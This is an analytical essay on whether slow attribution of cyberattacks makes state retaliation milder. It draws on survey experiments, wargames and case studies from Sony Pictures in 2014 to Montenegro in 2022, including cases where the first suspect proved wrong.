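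When the researchers asked instead about a hypothetical Russian-sponsored physical attack that stole large amounts of personal information, more than two thirds of respondents preferred offensive retaliation. The type of theft was similar, so the means of attack seems to have mattered a good deal.

The overall figure of 42% for offensive retaliation may be too low. The article also reports that 59% of men and 40% of women preferred a physical or cyber response, which would average 42% only if about nine in ten respondents were women. But even the breakdown by sex would put the overall figure at only around half.

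Within weeks of the discovery, people surveyed already either mostly preferred a mild response or were evenly divided. The sanctions and expulsions that the government announced in April were roughly what many Americans had wanted in the winter. People held this preference near the start, so the four-month delay can't explain it.

About half of respondents (48%) had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the hack. Among them, 39% supported a cyberattack in return, compared with 27% of those who had seen less. People who already favoured retaliation may follow such news more closely. But if news coverage increases support, a delay would calm the public only while the hack received little coverage.

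The researchers add that slow discovery and attribution make it hard to respond, and that delayed responses "may risk escalation more than they enable deterrence". This claim is consistent with Healey and Singh's worry about retaliation that arrives out of sequence, but the researchers' survey didn't test it.

### Cadets and officers

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who are closer than the general public to the people who carry out retaliation. Each cadet read that an attacker had "just crossed the Somali border" and attacked American forces in a coastal city, causing four American military and eight Somali civilian casualties. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor, and used a cyberattack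 or an armed attack. Cadets chose one response from a list that included doing nothing, denunciation, sanctions, cyber operations and a physical attack on the state responsible.

The attack had just happened in every version of the experiment, so timing did not vary. The experiment tested deniability, which Sukin and Hedgecock distinguish from uncertainty. A state can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out, as Russia did when it sent soldiers without insignia into Ukraine.

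After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. The researchers counted a response as escalation if it was more overt than the original attack, either in its means or in its target. By this definition, a cadet who answered a cyberattack with an armed attack on insurgents escalated, but one who answered an armed attack by the Iranian army with an armed attack on Iran did not. The 2023 experiment, which found that covertness reduces support for retaliation, measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

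The list of responses also has more options that escalate beyond a cyberattack than beyond an armed attack, so even cadets choosing at random would seem to escalate more after a cyberattack. For attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group, random choice would give 43% escalation after a cyberattack and 29% after an armed attack, a gap of 14 points. The actual figures were 54% and 9%, a gap of 45 points, so the list explains some of the effect but not most of it.

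In absolute terms, the cadets' responses to deniable attacks were milder. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% wanted a physical attack on Iran. When an Iranian-sponsored group attacked, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets given that scenario thought the group had strong ties to Iran. They generally chose a smaller target instead. One wrote that the United States shouldn't hold Iran accountable "just yet", but should take stronger action if the behaviour continued. Another worried that, without proof, the country would seem to be in the wrong.

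Deniability may explain some of the restraint that people credit to slow attribution, because cyberattacks are often both slow to attribute and easy to deny. If deniability makes responses milder even when the culprit is fairly obvious, identifying attackers faster would not necessarily make governments retaliate harder.

A third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack still preferred to respond with physical force. So any tendency to keep the response to a cyberattack within cyberspace is only partial, at least among future officers, who are more hawkish than civilians.

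In wargames, players make decisions for a whole government against an opponent who reacts. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider analysed games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, the officers who played were cautious about using cyber operations because they feared how the adversary would retaliate. In *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019), Schneider describes an emerging consensus among researchers that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory" and may even be the opposite.

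Unlike doubt about the culprit, fear of counter-retaliation discourages retaliation just as much when the attacker's identity is obvious, and perhaps more, because the victim then knows what weapons the attacker has. If this fear explains most of the caution in these games, the speed of attribution should matter little.

Schneider and two colleagues later ran a more controlled game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether each side had a cyber weapon that could disable the other's nuclear command systems, and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Players who were overconfident in their own cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they planned more aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. Here, too, uncertainty did less harm than confidence, but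 players were unsure whether technology would work, not who had attacked.

An Israeli game about a regional conflict went worse, with the United States and Russia nearly clashing. One participant concluded that local cyber events can quickly turn violent when leaders are unprepared.

To test the breathing-room argument directly, researchers would tell some teams immediately who had attacked them and make others wait, keeping everything else the same. The Naval War College findings and the nuclear game concern other questions.

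### Applying the results to leaders

Public opinion is one of several pressures on a leader, and Kreps and Das argue that it may matter more in cyber cases than in others, partly because governments have no settled rules for responding. They also point out that investigations take time, which lets leaders gauge the public mood before deciding. On this view, slow attribution increases the influence of public opinion, whether the public is calm or angry.

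Unlike survey respondents, governments can also often choose when attribution comes, and may do so with their response already in mind. Hedgecock argues in her thesis that the difficulty of attribution gives governments more freedom over when and how much to disclose, which helps them control escalation and political costs at home but weakens deterrence by punishment. If a president decides against retaliation and postpones the announcement for that reason, an observer will see a long delay followed by a mild response, even though the delay didn't cause it. Experiments on citizens avoid this problem by assigning the delay randomly, but researchers can't do that with presidents.

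There is some evidence that elites share the public's instincts. Sukin and Hedgecock cite Erik Lin-Greenberg's survey data from political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, in which an action's visibility was important to how intense it seemed. They also cite Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who studied cyber intrusions in the Gulf and found that governments chose face-saving, de-escalatory responses even when they were highly confident who the attacker was.

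Most surveys also describe an isolated attack. Respondents don't have to consider a standoff already under way, intelligence they can't disclose, or the adversary's next move, and a bad answer has no consequences for them. The results therefore apply more to the ordinary rivalry that the Lonergans studied than to the crises that worry Fischerkeller. Someone who wants to wait for 60% certainty about a bank theft might accept much less if the attack had blinded the country's radar.

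Wargames can include a crisis, but they compress time. Organisers can tell players that three months have passed, but the players won't have lost an election, moved on to other problems or watched the story drop out of the news, as happened in Washington during the SolarWinds lag. Games therefore leave out any cooling that depends on those changes. They can reproduce time pressure much more easily, so they are better suited to testing whether leaders act rashly with an hour to decide than whether they calm down over half a year.

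## What states did, and when, after major intrusions

Governments have experienced long waits that wargames can't reproduce, and officials have sometimes explained afterwards what they knew and why they held back. Their accounts give some indirect evidence of whether waiting changed a response or only postponed it.

### Sony Pictures, 2014

On 24 November 2014 a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of computers at Sony Pictures Entertainment, and over the next month it published films, salaries and executives' emails. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a CIA plot to assassinate Kim Jong Un, and North Korea had warned in June that releasing it would be "an act of war". Sony called in the FBI within hours of the attack.

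The NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, according to a New York Times story reproduced in the Department of Defense's *NY Times piece on Sony* (2015). Officials told the newspaper that they quickly identified the source of the Sony attack, and one at the White House said working out how to respond was "a lot harder". The access was less useful before the attack. The agency should have been able to see the first phishing emails in September, but nothing about them stood out, and the intruders then spent two months mapping Sony's systems. In early November James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had dinner in Pyongyang with the general he later held responsible, and did not mention Sony.

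On 16 December 2014 the hackers who had breached Sony threatened violence against cinemas that showed its film *The Interview*. Egloff's *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* (2020) treats this threat as the turning point. Sony cancelled the release the next day, and US officials told reporters that North Korea was "centrally involved", according to Fortune's *U.S. sees North Korea as culprit in Sony hack* (2014). The FBI formally accused North Korea on 19 December, 25 days after the breach was discovered. Its *Update in Sony Investigation* cited similarities with earlier North Korean malware and held back other evidence to protect sources. The same day President Obama promised to respond "proportionally", at a time and place of his choosing (AP's *Obama pledges proportional response to Sony hack*).

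The United States responded two weeks later, on 2 January 2015, by imposing sanctions on ten people and three North Korean organisations, including the country's main intelligence agency. All three organisations were already under American sanctions. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Executive Order* (2015) called this "the first aspect of our response". Part of the response may have been secret. North Korea's internet connections had failed for days in late December, and a senior congressman later called the outage retaliation. The Korea Herald relayed a Daily Beast report that the United States had carried out limited cyber operations against North Korea before the outage, to show North Korean officials that they were within reach, but had not caused the outage. Former intelligence officials said the United States would hesitate to take down the whole network because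 its own spies were using it.

The wait seems to have delayed the American response without weakening it. Officials had a suspect early, and much of the remaining work was choosing a response. During those weeks, the attackers went from leaking emails to threatening cinemagoers, which made the government more inclined to act. It is unclear whether an earlier accusation would have stopped them.

The wait also did not settle the public argument about the evidence. Prominent security specialists rejected the FBI's case, and the FBI's director released more details on 7 January, five days after the sanctions.

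### The Democratic National Committee, 2016

Two Russian hacking groups broke into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's national organisation. One had been there since at least the summer of 2015 and the other since April 2016. The DNC called in the security firm CrowdStrike that April, and on 14 June the DNC and the firm publicly blamed Russian espionage groups. The next day the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, posed as a lone hacker called Guccifer 2.0, claimed responsibility for the break-in and began publishing stolen documents.

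Senior White House officials mostly learned of the intrusion from the newspapers and took it for ordinary espionage, according to the third volume of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. On 22 July, WikiLeaks published about 20,000 stolen emails. Around the end of that month, CIA director John Brennan brought the White House secret intelligence that officials later described as their wake-up call.

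From then on the government's private and public positions diverged. Cabinet members met in a small group that did not include the White House's cybersecurity coordinator. The government sent Moscow at least five private warnings. Brennan warned the head of the FSB on 4 August, and Obama confronted Putin in person on 5 September. On 7 October Susan Rice, the national security adviser, gave the Russian ambassador a written message threatening greater economic damage than Russia had yet seen.

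The government publicly blamed Russia the same day, more than five months after the DNC had found the intruders and about two months after Brennan's briefing. Jeh Johnson, the homeland security secretary, expected the accusation to dominate the news. Within about an hour, the Washington Post released a damaging recording of Donald Trump, and WikiLeaks began publishing emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. The accusation got little attention, so the public anger that delay is supposed to reduce hardly had a chance to develop.

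The United States retaliated on 29 December 2016, 83 days after accusing Russia. It expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds, and sanctioned nine organisations and people, including the GRU and the FSB. Obama said that some further measures "will not be publicized" (Just Security, 2016).

The Senate committee lists six constraints on the administration, and only one of them is the time it took to attribute the attacks. Officials wanted a firm conclusion from the intelligence agencies before they spoke. Avril Haines, the deputy national security adviser, said they didn't want to make an accusation and then have to retract any of it. They also worried that a public warning would look partisan or undermine confidence in the election. They feared that Russia, if provoked, could tamper with voter rolls or vote counts. Rice said they didn't want to "preemptively poke the hornet's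 nest". The group discussed punishing Russia before the election but decided against it for that reason.

So the wish to avoid escalation caused the restraint before the election as well as much of the delay.

The delay may still have weakened the eventual punishment, because by December the administration had only weeks left. The White House's sanctions official said that economic sanctions "relied on psychology to be effective" and that nobody could promise what the next administration would do with them. Other reasons for a mild response would have applied in August too. The Treasury thought it had run out of measures that would hurt Russia without also hurting America or its allies. The State Department expected Russia to expel American diplomats in return, and the Pentagon and the NSA feared that cyber retaliation would expose their methods.

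Officials disagree about whether the private warnings worked. Rice saw no sign of new hacking afterwards and thought they had some effect, but she wasn't completely sure. The committee found that the GRU examined county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida as late as October, and sent more than 100 malicious emails to Florida election officials days before the vote. Obama had threatened serious consequences for any further interference, which meant the government had to notice and attribute new activity quickly. But on 7 October officials said they could not yet attribute the probing of state election systems to the Russian government, although it came from servers that mostly belonged to a Russian company. In a separate statement, five Republican senators argued that the administration should have prepared its options months earlier and that waiting had "enabled continued Russian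 meddling".

### Israel and Iran, 2020

On 24 and 25 April 2020, hackers tried to take control of computers that run pumps and treatment plants in Israel's water and sewage system, but caused little disruption. Israeli ministers reportedly discussed the attack in early May, and on 8 May the Washington Post linked it to Iran, citing foreign intelligence officials. The Israeli government did not formally accuse anyone.

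On 9 May the computers that direct traffic at Shahid Rajaee, a large Iranian port near the Strait of Hormuz, crashed. Trucks queued for miles and ships waited offshore. Iran's port authority said the next day that a cyberattack had damaged some private companies' systems. On 18 May the Washington Post, citing foreign officials, reported that Israel appeared to have carried out the attack in response to the one on its water system. Israel never confirmed this.

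If the reports are right, Israel took about 15 days to discover the attack, attribute it privately, choose a target and strike. This is the quickest retaliation among these cases, and the lack of a public attribution didn't slow it. The response was mild, causing expensive disruption but no reported deaths, even though the original target was a water supply. A long cooling-off period can't explain that mildness.

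Secrecy may have done more than time to contain the exchange. Neither government had announced a grievance, so neither had to show its own public that it had won. The exchange may have continued, since Israel's water authority confirmed two more small attacks on agricultural water facilities that summer, but reports didn't establish who carried them out.

### Albania, 2022

On 15 July 2022, an attack using ransomware and disk-wiping malware forced the Albanian government to shut down its online public services. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility and published stolen documents. In its messages, the group denounced the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group with a camp in Albania. In early August, Mandiant attributed the attack with moderate confidence to people acting in support of Iran, while the FBI and Microsoft were helping the government investigate.

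On 7 September 2022, 54 days after the cyberattack on Albania, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. The United States backed the accusation that day and sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. No government had cut diplomatic ties over a cyberattack before. Rama later said he had also considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5.

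The wait before blaming Iran does not seem to have calmed the Albanian government, and it may have allowed a harsher response, because Prime Minister Edi Rama gained evidence and allies during the investigation. But Albania risked little by breaking with Iran, since it had already expelled the Iranian ambassador in 2018 and two more diplomats in 2020, and the two countries traded little. Germany or Japan would have lost far more by doing the same.

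A second wave of attacks hit Albanian systems in September, including the one police use to record border crossings. The FBI and CISA wrote later that month that the Iranian attackers were probably retaliating for the public accusation and the broken diplomatic ties. They also found that the intruders had first entered the network about 14 months before the July attack, so the accusation came about two months after the attack but about 16 months after the intrusion began.

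### European sanctions in 2025

On 27 January 2025, the European Union sanctioned three officers of the GRU's Unit 29155 over the 2020 theft of documents from Estonian ministries. The sanctions came more than four years after the theft but less than five months after Estonia publicly attributed it. Estonian prosecutors had already issued arrest warrants for the three officers. On the day of Estonia's announcement, American prosecutors unsealed charges against five members of the unit and a civilian who helped them.

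The timing of the sanctions probably had more to do with events in 2024 than with the 2020 intrusion. Bund and colleagues think the sanctions signalled that European governments were watching Russia's more recent sabotage, which they link to the same unit. If so, the delay changed the purpose of the sanctions, and the EU was using the old intrusion as a well-documented reason to act against people it had newer complaints about. The SolarWinds sanctions similarly covered election interference as well as the hack.

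### How often governments respond at all

Five chosen cases can't show what governments normally do. In a Cato Institute paper, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Of these, 89 (about 33%) drew a cyber operation in return within a year. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website or briefly blocking one. Another 25 were American operations against Russian and Chinese hackers who had repeatedly targeted the United States, often after American operators had waited inside the hackers' networks to collect intelligence. The remaining ten, under 4% of all the operations, were also above the minor level.

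Replies were usually no more severe than the original attack. Espionage drew little escalation. Only 11 of the 272 operations seem to have produced even a temporary political concession, and each of those came alongside diplomacy, sanctions or military threats.

These figures are good evidence that cyber retaliation was uncommon and usually mild, but weaker evidence of why. The count covers only cyber replies, so it would leave out the sanctions after the Sony attack. The headline figures also don't sort operations by how long attribution took. And if the one-year limit runs from the start of an operation, the count excludes any retaliation by a victim that needs 14 months to discover the intruder.

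American approval rules could also delay a reply, even when nobody doubted who had attacked. A directive that President Obama issued in October 2012 required several agencies to review offensive cyber operations carefully, and in August 2018 President Trump gave the military more freedom to launch them. Valeriano and Jensen thought the review had helped prevent escalation. They predicted that removing it would make rivals more fearful, but their data end in 2016, before the change. Dropping such a review might have quite different effects from attributing attacks faster.

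Bund and colleagues studied political responses to incidents in EU countries between 2022 and 2024, counting protest notes, officials' statements and offers of help as well as punishments. The response rate did not rise steadily with the intensity of the incident. Governments responded to 19.4% of incidents in the lowest intensity category, 25.5% in the next and 33.3% in category 6, near the top of the range observed, but the rate was lower for the categories in between. High-intensity incidents are rare, so the 33.3% may rest on only a few cases.

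They argue that governments respond to minor attacks because those attacks are visible. When a flood of traffic takes a ministry's website offline, everyone can see it, and officials want to reassure people. In 2024 the French prime minister's office described one such flood as an attack of "unprecedented intensity", which an unnamed source in the national cybersecurity agency later called an exaggeration. Governments often deal with serious but common incidents, such as ransomware, through general programmes instead.

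About 27.5% of the political responses came without an earlier public attribution. But every EU package of cyber sanctions, including the one in January 2025, followed a public attribution by a member state or another country.

### Other explanations for restraint

Limited damage is the simplest rival explanation, and the Lonergans also cite it. It fits the data from 2000 to 2016 well, since only about 15% of the operations aimed to damage or destroy anything.

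Governments also tolerate espionage because they do it themselves. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken millions of personnel files, including security clearance records, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Within weeks James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, and also said that one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" for what they had done. According to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), the government had still not publicly accused China of responsibility two years later.

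Protecting intelligence sources can both slow an accusation and weaken a response. Before the 2016 sanctions, intelligence officials worried about naming Russian intelligence agencies in an American order, and after the Sony hack, the United States risked losing its access to North Korea's networks. If the same worry delays the accusation and softens the punishment, long delays and weak responses will occur together even though neither causes the other.

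Kello (2021) argues in *Cyber legalism* that Western governments fail to punish cyberattacks because they rely on international law, which gives them few grounds for a strong response to attacks that do great harm without violence. He says they also lack a developed doctrine for "unpeace", his term for the wide area between war and ordinary rivalry. One of his examples is France, where an adviser to Emmanuel Macron warned that the country was ready to retaliate for Russian cyberattacks, but no punishment followed the theft and release of Macron's campaign emails in 2017.

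Kello considers whether governments retaliate harshly in secret, but has found no evidence that they do. He quotes a former senior British official who said that silence often meant "nothing actually happened". A lack of evidence is weaker support in this field than in most, since the reported operations against North Korea and the Iranian port became known only through leaks. Both were small, though, so they contradict him only slightly.

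In Kello's view, faster attribution alone would change little, because a government with no plan for punishing an attacker would still have no plan if it identified the attacker sooner. He and the Lonergans would agree that responses have been mild, but they disagree about whether that is a success.

Simply comparing how often governments retaliate after fast and slow attributions can be misleading. Suppose governments retaliate for 50% of sabotage and 10% of espionage, regardless of how quickly the attacks are attributed. Because sabotage is usually attributed faster, retaliation would still be more common after fast attributions.

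| | Sabotage | Espionage | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 quick attributions | 40 cases, 20 retaliations | 10 cases, 1 retaliation | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| 50 slow attributions | 10 cases, 5 retaliations | 40 cases, 4 retaliations | 9 of 50 (18%) |

Retaliation looks much milder in the cases that took longer to attribute, but only because most of them were espionage. A fair test of how delay affects retaliation has to compare attacks of the same kind.

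### Quick and slow attributions compared

There are too few cases for a proper test. Four attacks that disrupted or destroyed systems, or tried to, give a rough comparison.

| Attack | Discovery to public attribution | Discovery to first reported response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli water systems, 2020 | No formal attribution | 15 days | Cyberattack on an Iranian port |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 25 days | 39 days at most | Sanctions, possibly small cyber operations |
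| Albania, 2022 | 54 days | 54 days | Broken diplomatic relations |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 8 months | Almost 9 months | American sanctions on Russian officers and agencies |

Responses don't get steadily milder further down the table, as they would if delay reliably calmed governments. Albania took twice as long as the United States had taken over Sony, yet it responded more drastically. NotPetya is more consistent with a calming effect, because it was the most damaging of the four attacks and drew only sanctions. But that mild response could also have other causes. Russia is a nuclear power, and it was attacking Ukraine, which was already fighting Russian-backed forces, so the White House had less reason than Ukraine to treat the worm as an attack on itself.

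Quick attributions have often led to mild responses too. The Dutch caught the GRU officers at the OPCW in the act and put them on a plane home. When the White House blamed Russia within three days for attacking Ukrainian banks in February 2022, it attached no punishment to the accusation. When a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian one, Russia had no doubt who was responsible. A wave of denial-of-service attacks then hit Turkish banks and government websites, which Valeriano and Jensen read as a way for Russia to retaliate without a military clash.

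The most violent reply to a cyber operation was also very fast. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, during or shortly after the attempted cyberattack that prompted the strike. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the case doesn't show that fast attribution caused the violence. It does fit Fischerkeller's warning that peacetime restraint may not last in a crisis, which is one reason not to assume that states will always respond as calmly as they did in the other cases.

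### The sinking of the *Cheonan*

One rival explanation for mild responses to cyberattacks is that the attacks do little damage. That explanation doesn't apply to the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, an attack with conventional weapons. On the night of 26 March 2010, the ship broke in two and sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. Many people suspected North Korea at once, but a mine or an accident was also possible, and President Lee Myung-bak asked for patience until investigators had finished.

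South Korea raised the wreck of its warship Cheonan in April 2010 and brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. On 15 May a trawler dredged up parts of a torpedo's propeller and motor. On 20 May, 55 days after the sinking, the investigators concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo. On 24 May President Lee Myung-bak stopped most trade with North Korea, closed South Korean waters to its ships and took the case to the UN Security Council. In July the Council condemned the attack without saying who had carried it out. North Korea denied responsibility throughout.

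The inquiry took almost exactly as long as Albania's, and it clearly improved the evidence, because the torpedo parts turned up in its last week. It is also the best support here for the breathing-room argument. Forty-six deaths could have led to a military strike, but South Korea responded with trade restrictions and diplomacy.

But South Korea had other reasons for restraint. North Korea had nuclear weapons and enough artillery near the border to severely damage Seoul, and Lee would have had to consider both even if he had known the culprit that night.

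Events later that year help to separate the explanations. On 23 November North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. No investigation was needed to identify the attacker, and South Korean artillery returned fire within about a quarter of an hour. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that South Korea had originally planned to retaliate further with aircraft and artillery, and that he, Obama and others spent days on the telephone urging restraint. South Korea did not carry out the strikes.

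South Korea knew at once who was shelling the island and immediately fired back, which supports the idea that the *Cheonan* inquiry prevented a more dangerous response. But returning fire at guns that were still shelling the island is a different decision from striking weeks later. Once the shelling stopped, South Korea again held back from a larger attack, even though it knew exactly who was responsible. American pressure and the danger to Seoul were enough to restrain it.

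## Cases in which the first suspect was wrong

The *Cheonan* inquiry confirmed what many South Koreans had suspected on the night of the sinking. The case for delay is stronger when the first suspicion is wrong, because nearly all the benefit of waiting in the worked example came from sparing innocent suspects. In four cyber cases, the first suspicion later changed. The table measures time from the day the victim noticed the attack.

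| Case | First suspect | When doubt set in | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq, within days | About 1 week, with proof after 24 days | Teenagers in California and Israel |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | Islamic State supporters, the same night | 2 months | Russian military intelligence |
| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among others, within days | 5 days, with proof of forgery after about 4 weeks | Russian military intelligence |
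| Montenegro, 2022 | The Russian government, after 6 days | 10 days | Probably a criminal gang |

No government is known to have retaliated against the first suspect in any of these cases.

### Solar Sunrise, 1998

On 2 February 1998, analysts at a US Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed intruders entering unclassified military networks through Harvard and other universities. The intruders exploited a flaw in the Solaris operating system that the military had told its administrators the previous December to fix. They planted a program to gather data and came back later to collect it. Officials called the case Solar Sunrise.

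The United States was then sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. Investigators found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). Early in the search, deputy defence secretary John Hamre told President Clinton that the attacks might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. CBS News' *A Hack In The Military's Armor* reports that the United States was about to launch cruise missiles at Iraq at the time.

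The suspicion weakened quickly. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week officials "became convinced that it was probably hackers", though the foreign link kept them unsure. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1999), lists the reasons to suspect hackers. The intrusions looked a little like the games hackers play, and nobody had used the access to damage anything. Neither point ruled out the worst case on the same slide, that a coordinated strategic attack was still being prepared.

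To prove who was responsible, investigators had to trace the connection back to its source. They needed a court order to go beyond the nearest internet provider, and they sought nine. Meanwhile, they quietly blocked the intruders from new sites and steered them to ones already compromised, where the intruders could download only worthless material. Investigators traced the connection to a house in Cloverdale, California. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds, and on 18 March Israeli police arrested the older teenager who had guided them.

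Before the intruders were identified, the Pentagon set up a 24-hour watch, patched vulnerable machines and planned for losing part of its network. These measures made sense whoever was responsible. The official accounts mention no plan to strike Iraq over the intrusions, so it would go too far to say that the delay prevented a war. But the forces were in place, and if Washington had acted on its first suspicion, it would have punished Iraq for intrusions carried out by teenagers.

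Solar Sunrise partly supports Fischerkeller's warning about crises. The standoff did lead officials to suspect the other side almost at once, but they kept investigating. Waiting was fairly easy because the intruders never reached a classified system, and on 25 February Hamre knew of no permanent damage (Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998)). Waiting three weeks for a trace would have been much harder if the intruders had grounded military aircraft.

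### TV5Monde, 2015

At 10 p.m. on 8 April 2015, hackers took the French-language broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its social media accounts with Islamic State propaganda. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate and complained about French military action in Iraq. According to Davis and colleagues, many people immediately blamed jihadists. CFR's *Compromise of TV5 Monde* states that the French authorities also believed jihadists were responsible.

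The morning after the attack, France's cybersecurity agency sent four experts to TV5Monde, and thirteen people were working there by evening (ANSSI's *Attaque informatique contre TV5 Monde* (2015)). Investigators eventually dated the first break-in to 23 January, 75 days before the screens went dark. The attackers had used software tailored to the station's systems, and the director-general, Yves Bigot, said the station had been "a couple of hours" from being lost for good, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*.

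In June a French judicial source confirmed a report in *L'Express* that investigators were leaning towards Russian hackers and that the jihadist theory was no longer the main lead (The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015)). The security firm FireEye had linked the attack to the group APT28 by comparing its servers, malicious software and timestamps with those of earlier intrusions. A researcher also suspected APT28 in June of breaching the Bundestag.

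The evidence was not yet conclusive. *L'Express* had shown the security firm Trend Micro technical traces that ANSSI had shared. They proved that APT28's malware had infected the station but did not connect the infection to the April attack. An article copied by Packet Storm quotes Trend Micro's view that the most likely explanation was two unrelated incidents. In that case, Russian spies and jihadist vandals had both been in the network, and the first suspicion could still have been right.

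The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) officially blamed Russian military intelligence on 29 April 2025. The main suspect had changed after two months. The evidence may have become stronger over the following ten years, but the publicly named suspect did not change again, and Russia avoided an official French accusation during that time.

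The early mistake seems to have had little effect on French policy towards the Islamic State, which France was already fighting. A question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, mentions two measures that did not depend on the culprit being a jihadist: 200 extra intelligence posts, which the president had announced to strengthen cyber defence, and a bill to give the intelligence services more powers.

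### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware cut off reporters' Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline, which stopped some people from printing their tickets. It also hit the IT company Atos and two ski resort hotels. Researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Within days of the 2018 Olympic Destroyer attack, research teams had found features they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea (CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*). Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, warned that this mixture might be a false flag meant to confuse researchers.

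The security company Kaspersky found the strongest clue pointing to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden block of data, called the Rich header, in the programs they build, and it records which tools were used. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in a file from Bluenoroff, a branch of the North Korean Lazarus group, and no other file in Kaspersky's collection had it. Kaspersky's researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

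Kaspersky explains that its researchers changed their minds after working at one of the affected sites in South Korea, where the motive and some of the methods did not fit Lazarus. They then checked each feature in the header against the program by hand. The two did not match, so somebody had copied the header from Lazarus's software. Kaspersky published the finding in early March, about four weeks after the attack. One of its researchers, Vitaly Kamluk, said the attackers "counted on the fact that forgery of this artifact is very hard to prove" (SecurityWeek).

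This removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify anyone else, and Kamluk said he did not know who was behind the attack. The authorities had not yet named a suspect, according to SBS's *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, so no government had an accusation to withdraw. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

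### Montenegro, 2022

A cyberattack on the Montenegrin government's servers began on 20 August 2022, just after parliament had voted the government out. On 26 August the outgoing prime minister, Dritan Abazović, said the authorities could not confirm who was behind it. Later that day, officials from the national intelligence agency publicly blamed Russia, the first suspect. Another official, Dušan Polović, said "with certainty" that the attack came directly from Russia, according to Silicon UK's *Cuba Ransomware Hackers Claim Montenegro Government Attack* (2022).

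Russia was a reasonable suspect in the 2022 cyberattack on Montenegro. Lonergan and Smith (2022), in *Who Attacked Montenegro?*, point out that researchers had linked many of the attacks on the country in 2016 and 2017 to APT28, that Russia had backed a coup attempt there to keep it out of NATO, and that Montenegro had just joined EU sanctions over Ukraine. All of this was evidence of motive, and the security writer Bruce Schneier had seen no other kind. He wrote on 2 September that the case against Russia amounted to "they're the obvious perpetrator" (Schneier (2022), in *Montenegro Is the Victim of a Cyberattack*).

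Four days after the accusation against Russia, a ransomware gang called Cuba listed Montenegro's parliament among its victims and said it had stolen financial documents. Schneier noted that the government was hedging by 12 September. According to an Associated Press story copied by Softnews, officials now thought the likely culprit was a Russian-speaking gang that the Kremlin generally leaves alone as long as it doesn't attack Russia's allies. The national security agency continued to blame Russia.

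The dispute is partly about who is ultimately responsible, the last of Lin's levels of attribution. Someone who thinks a state is accountable for the criminals it shelters could accept all the new evidence and still blame Moscow.

Montenegro did not retaliate. France and the United States sent investigators, though they might have done so for an ally whose government services were down even if it had not blamed Russia. But NATO had affirmed a year earlier that Article 5 applied to cyberspace, and Lonergan and Smith worry about what follows when a member blames Russia for something Russia may not have done. The case fits Lonergan's breathing-room argument, since the government would have had the gang's claim if it had waited four more days.

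### What allowed the corrections

In all four cases the original evidence was wrong or incomplete, and investigators needed evidence that the attacker had not chosen to show them. The Californian teenagers routed their traffic through the Gulf, but a court-ordered trace led back to their house. The TV5Monde hackers wrote jihadist slogans, but researchers recognised the servers and malware they left behind. The forged header in the Olympic malware did not match the rest of the program.

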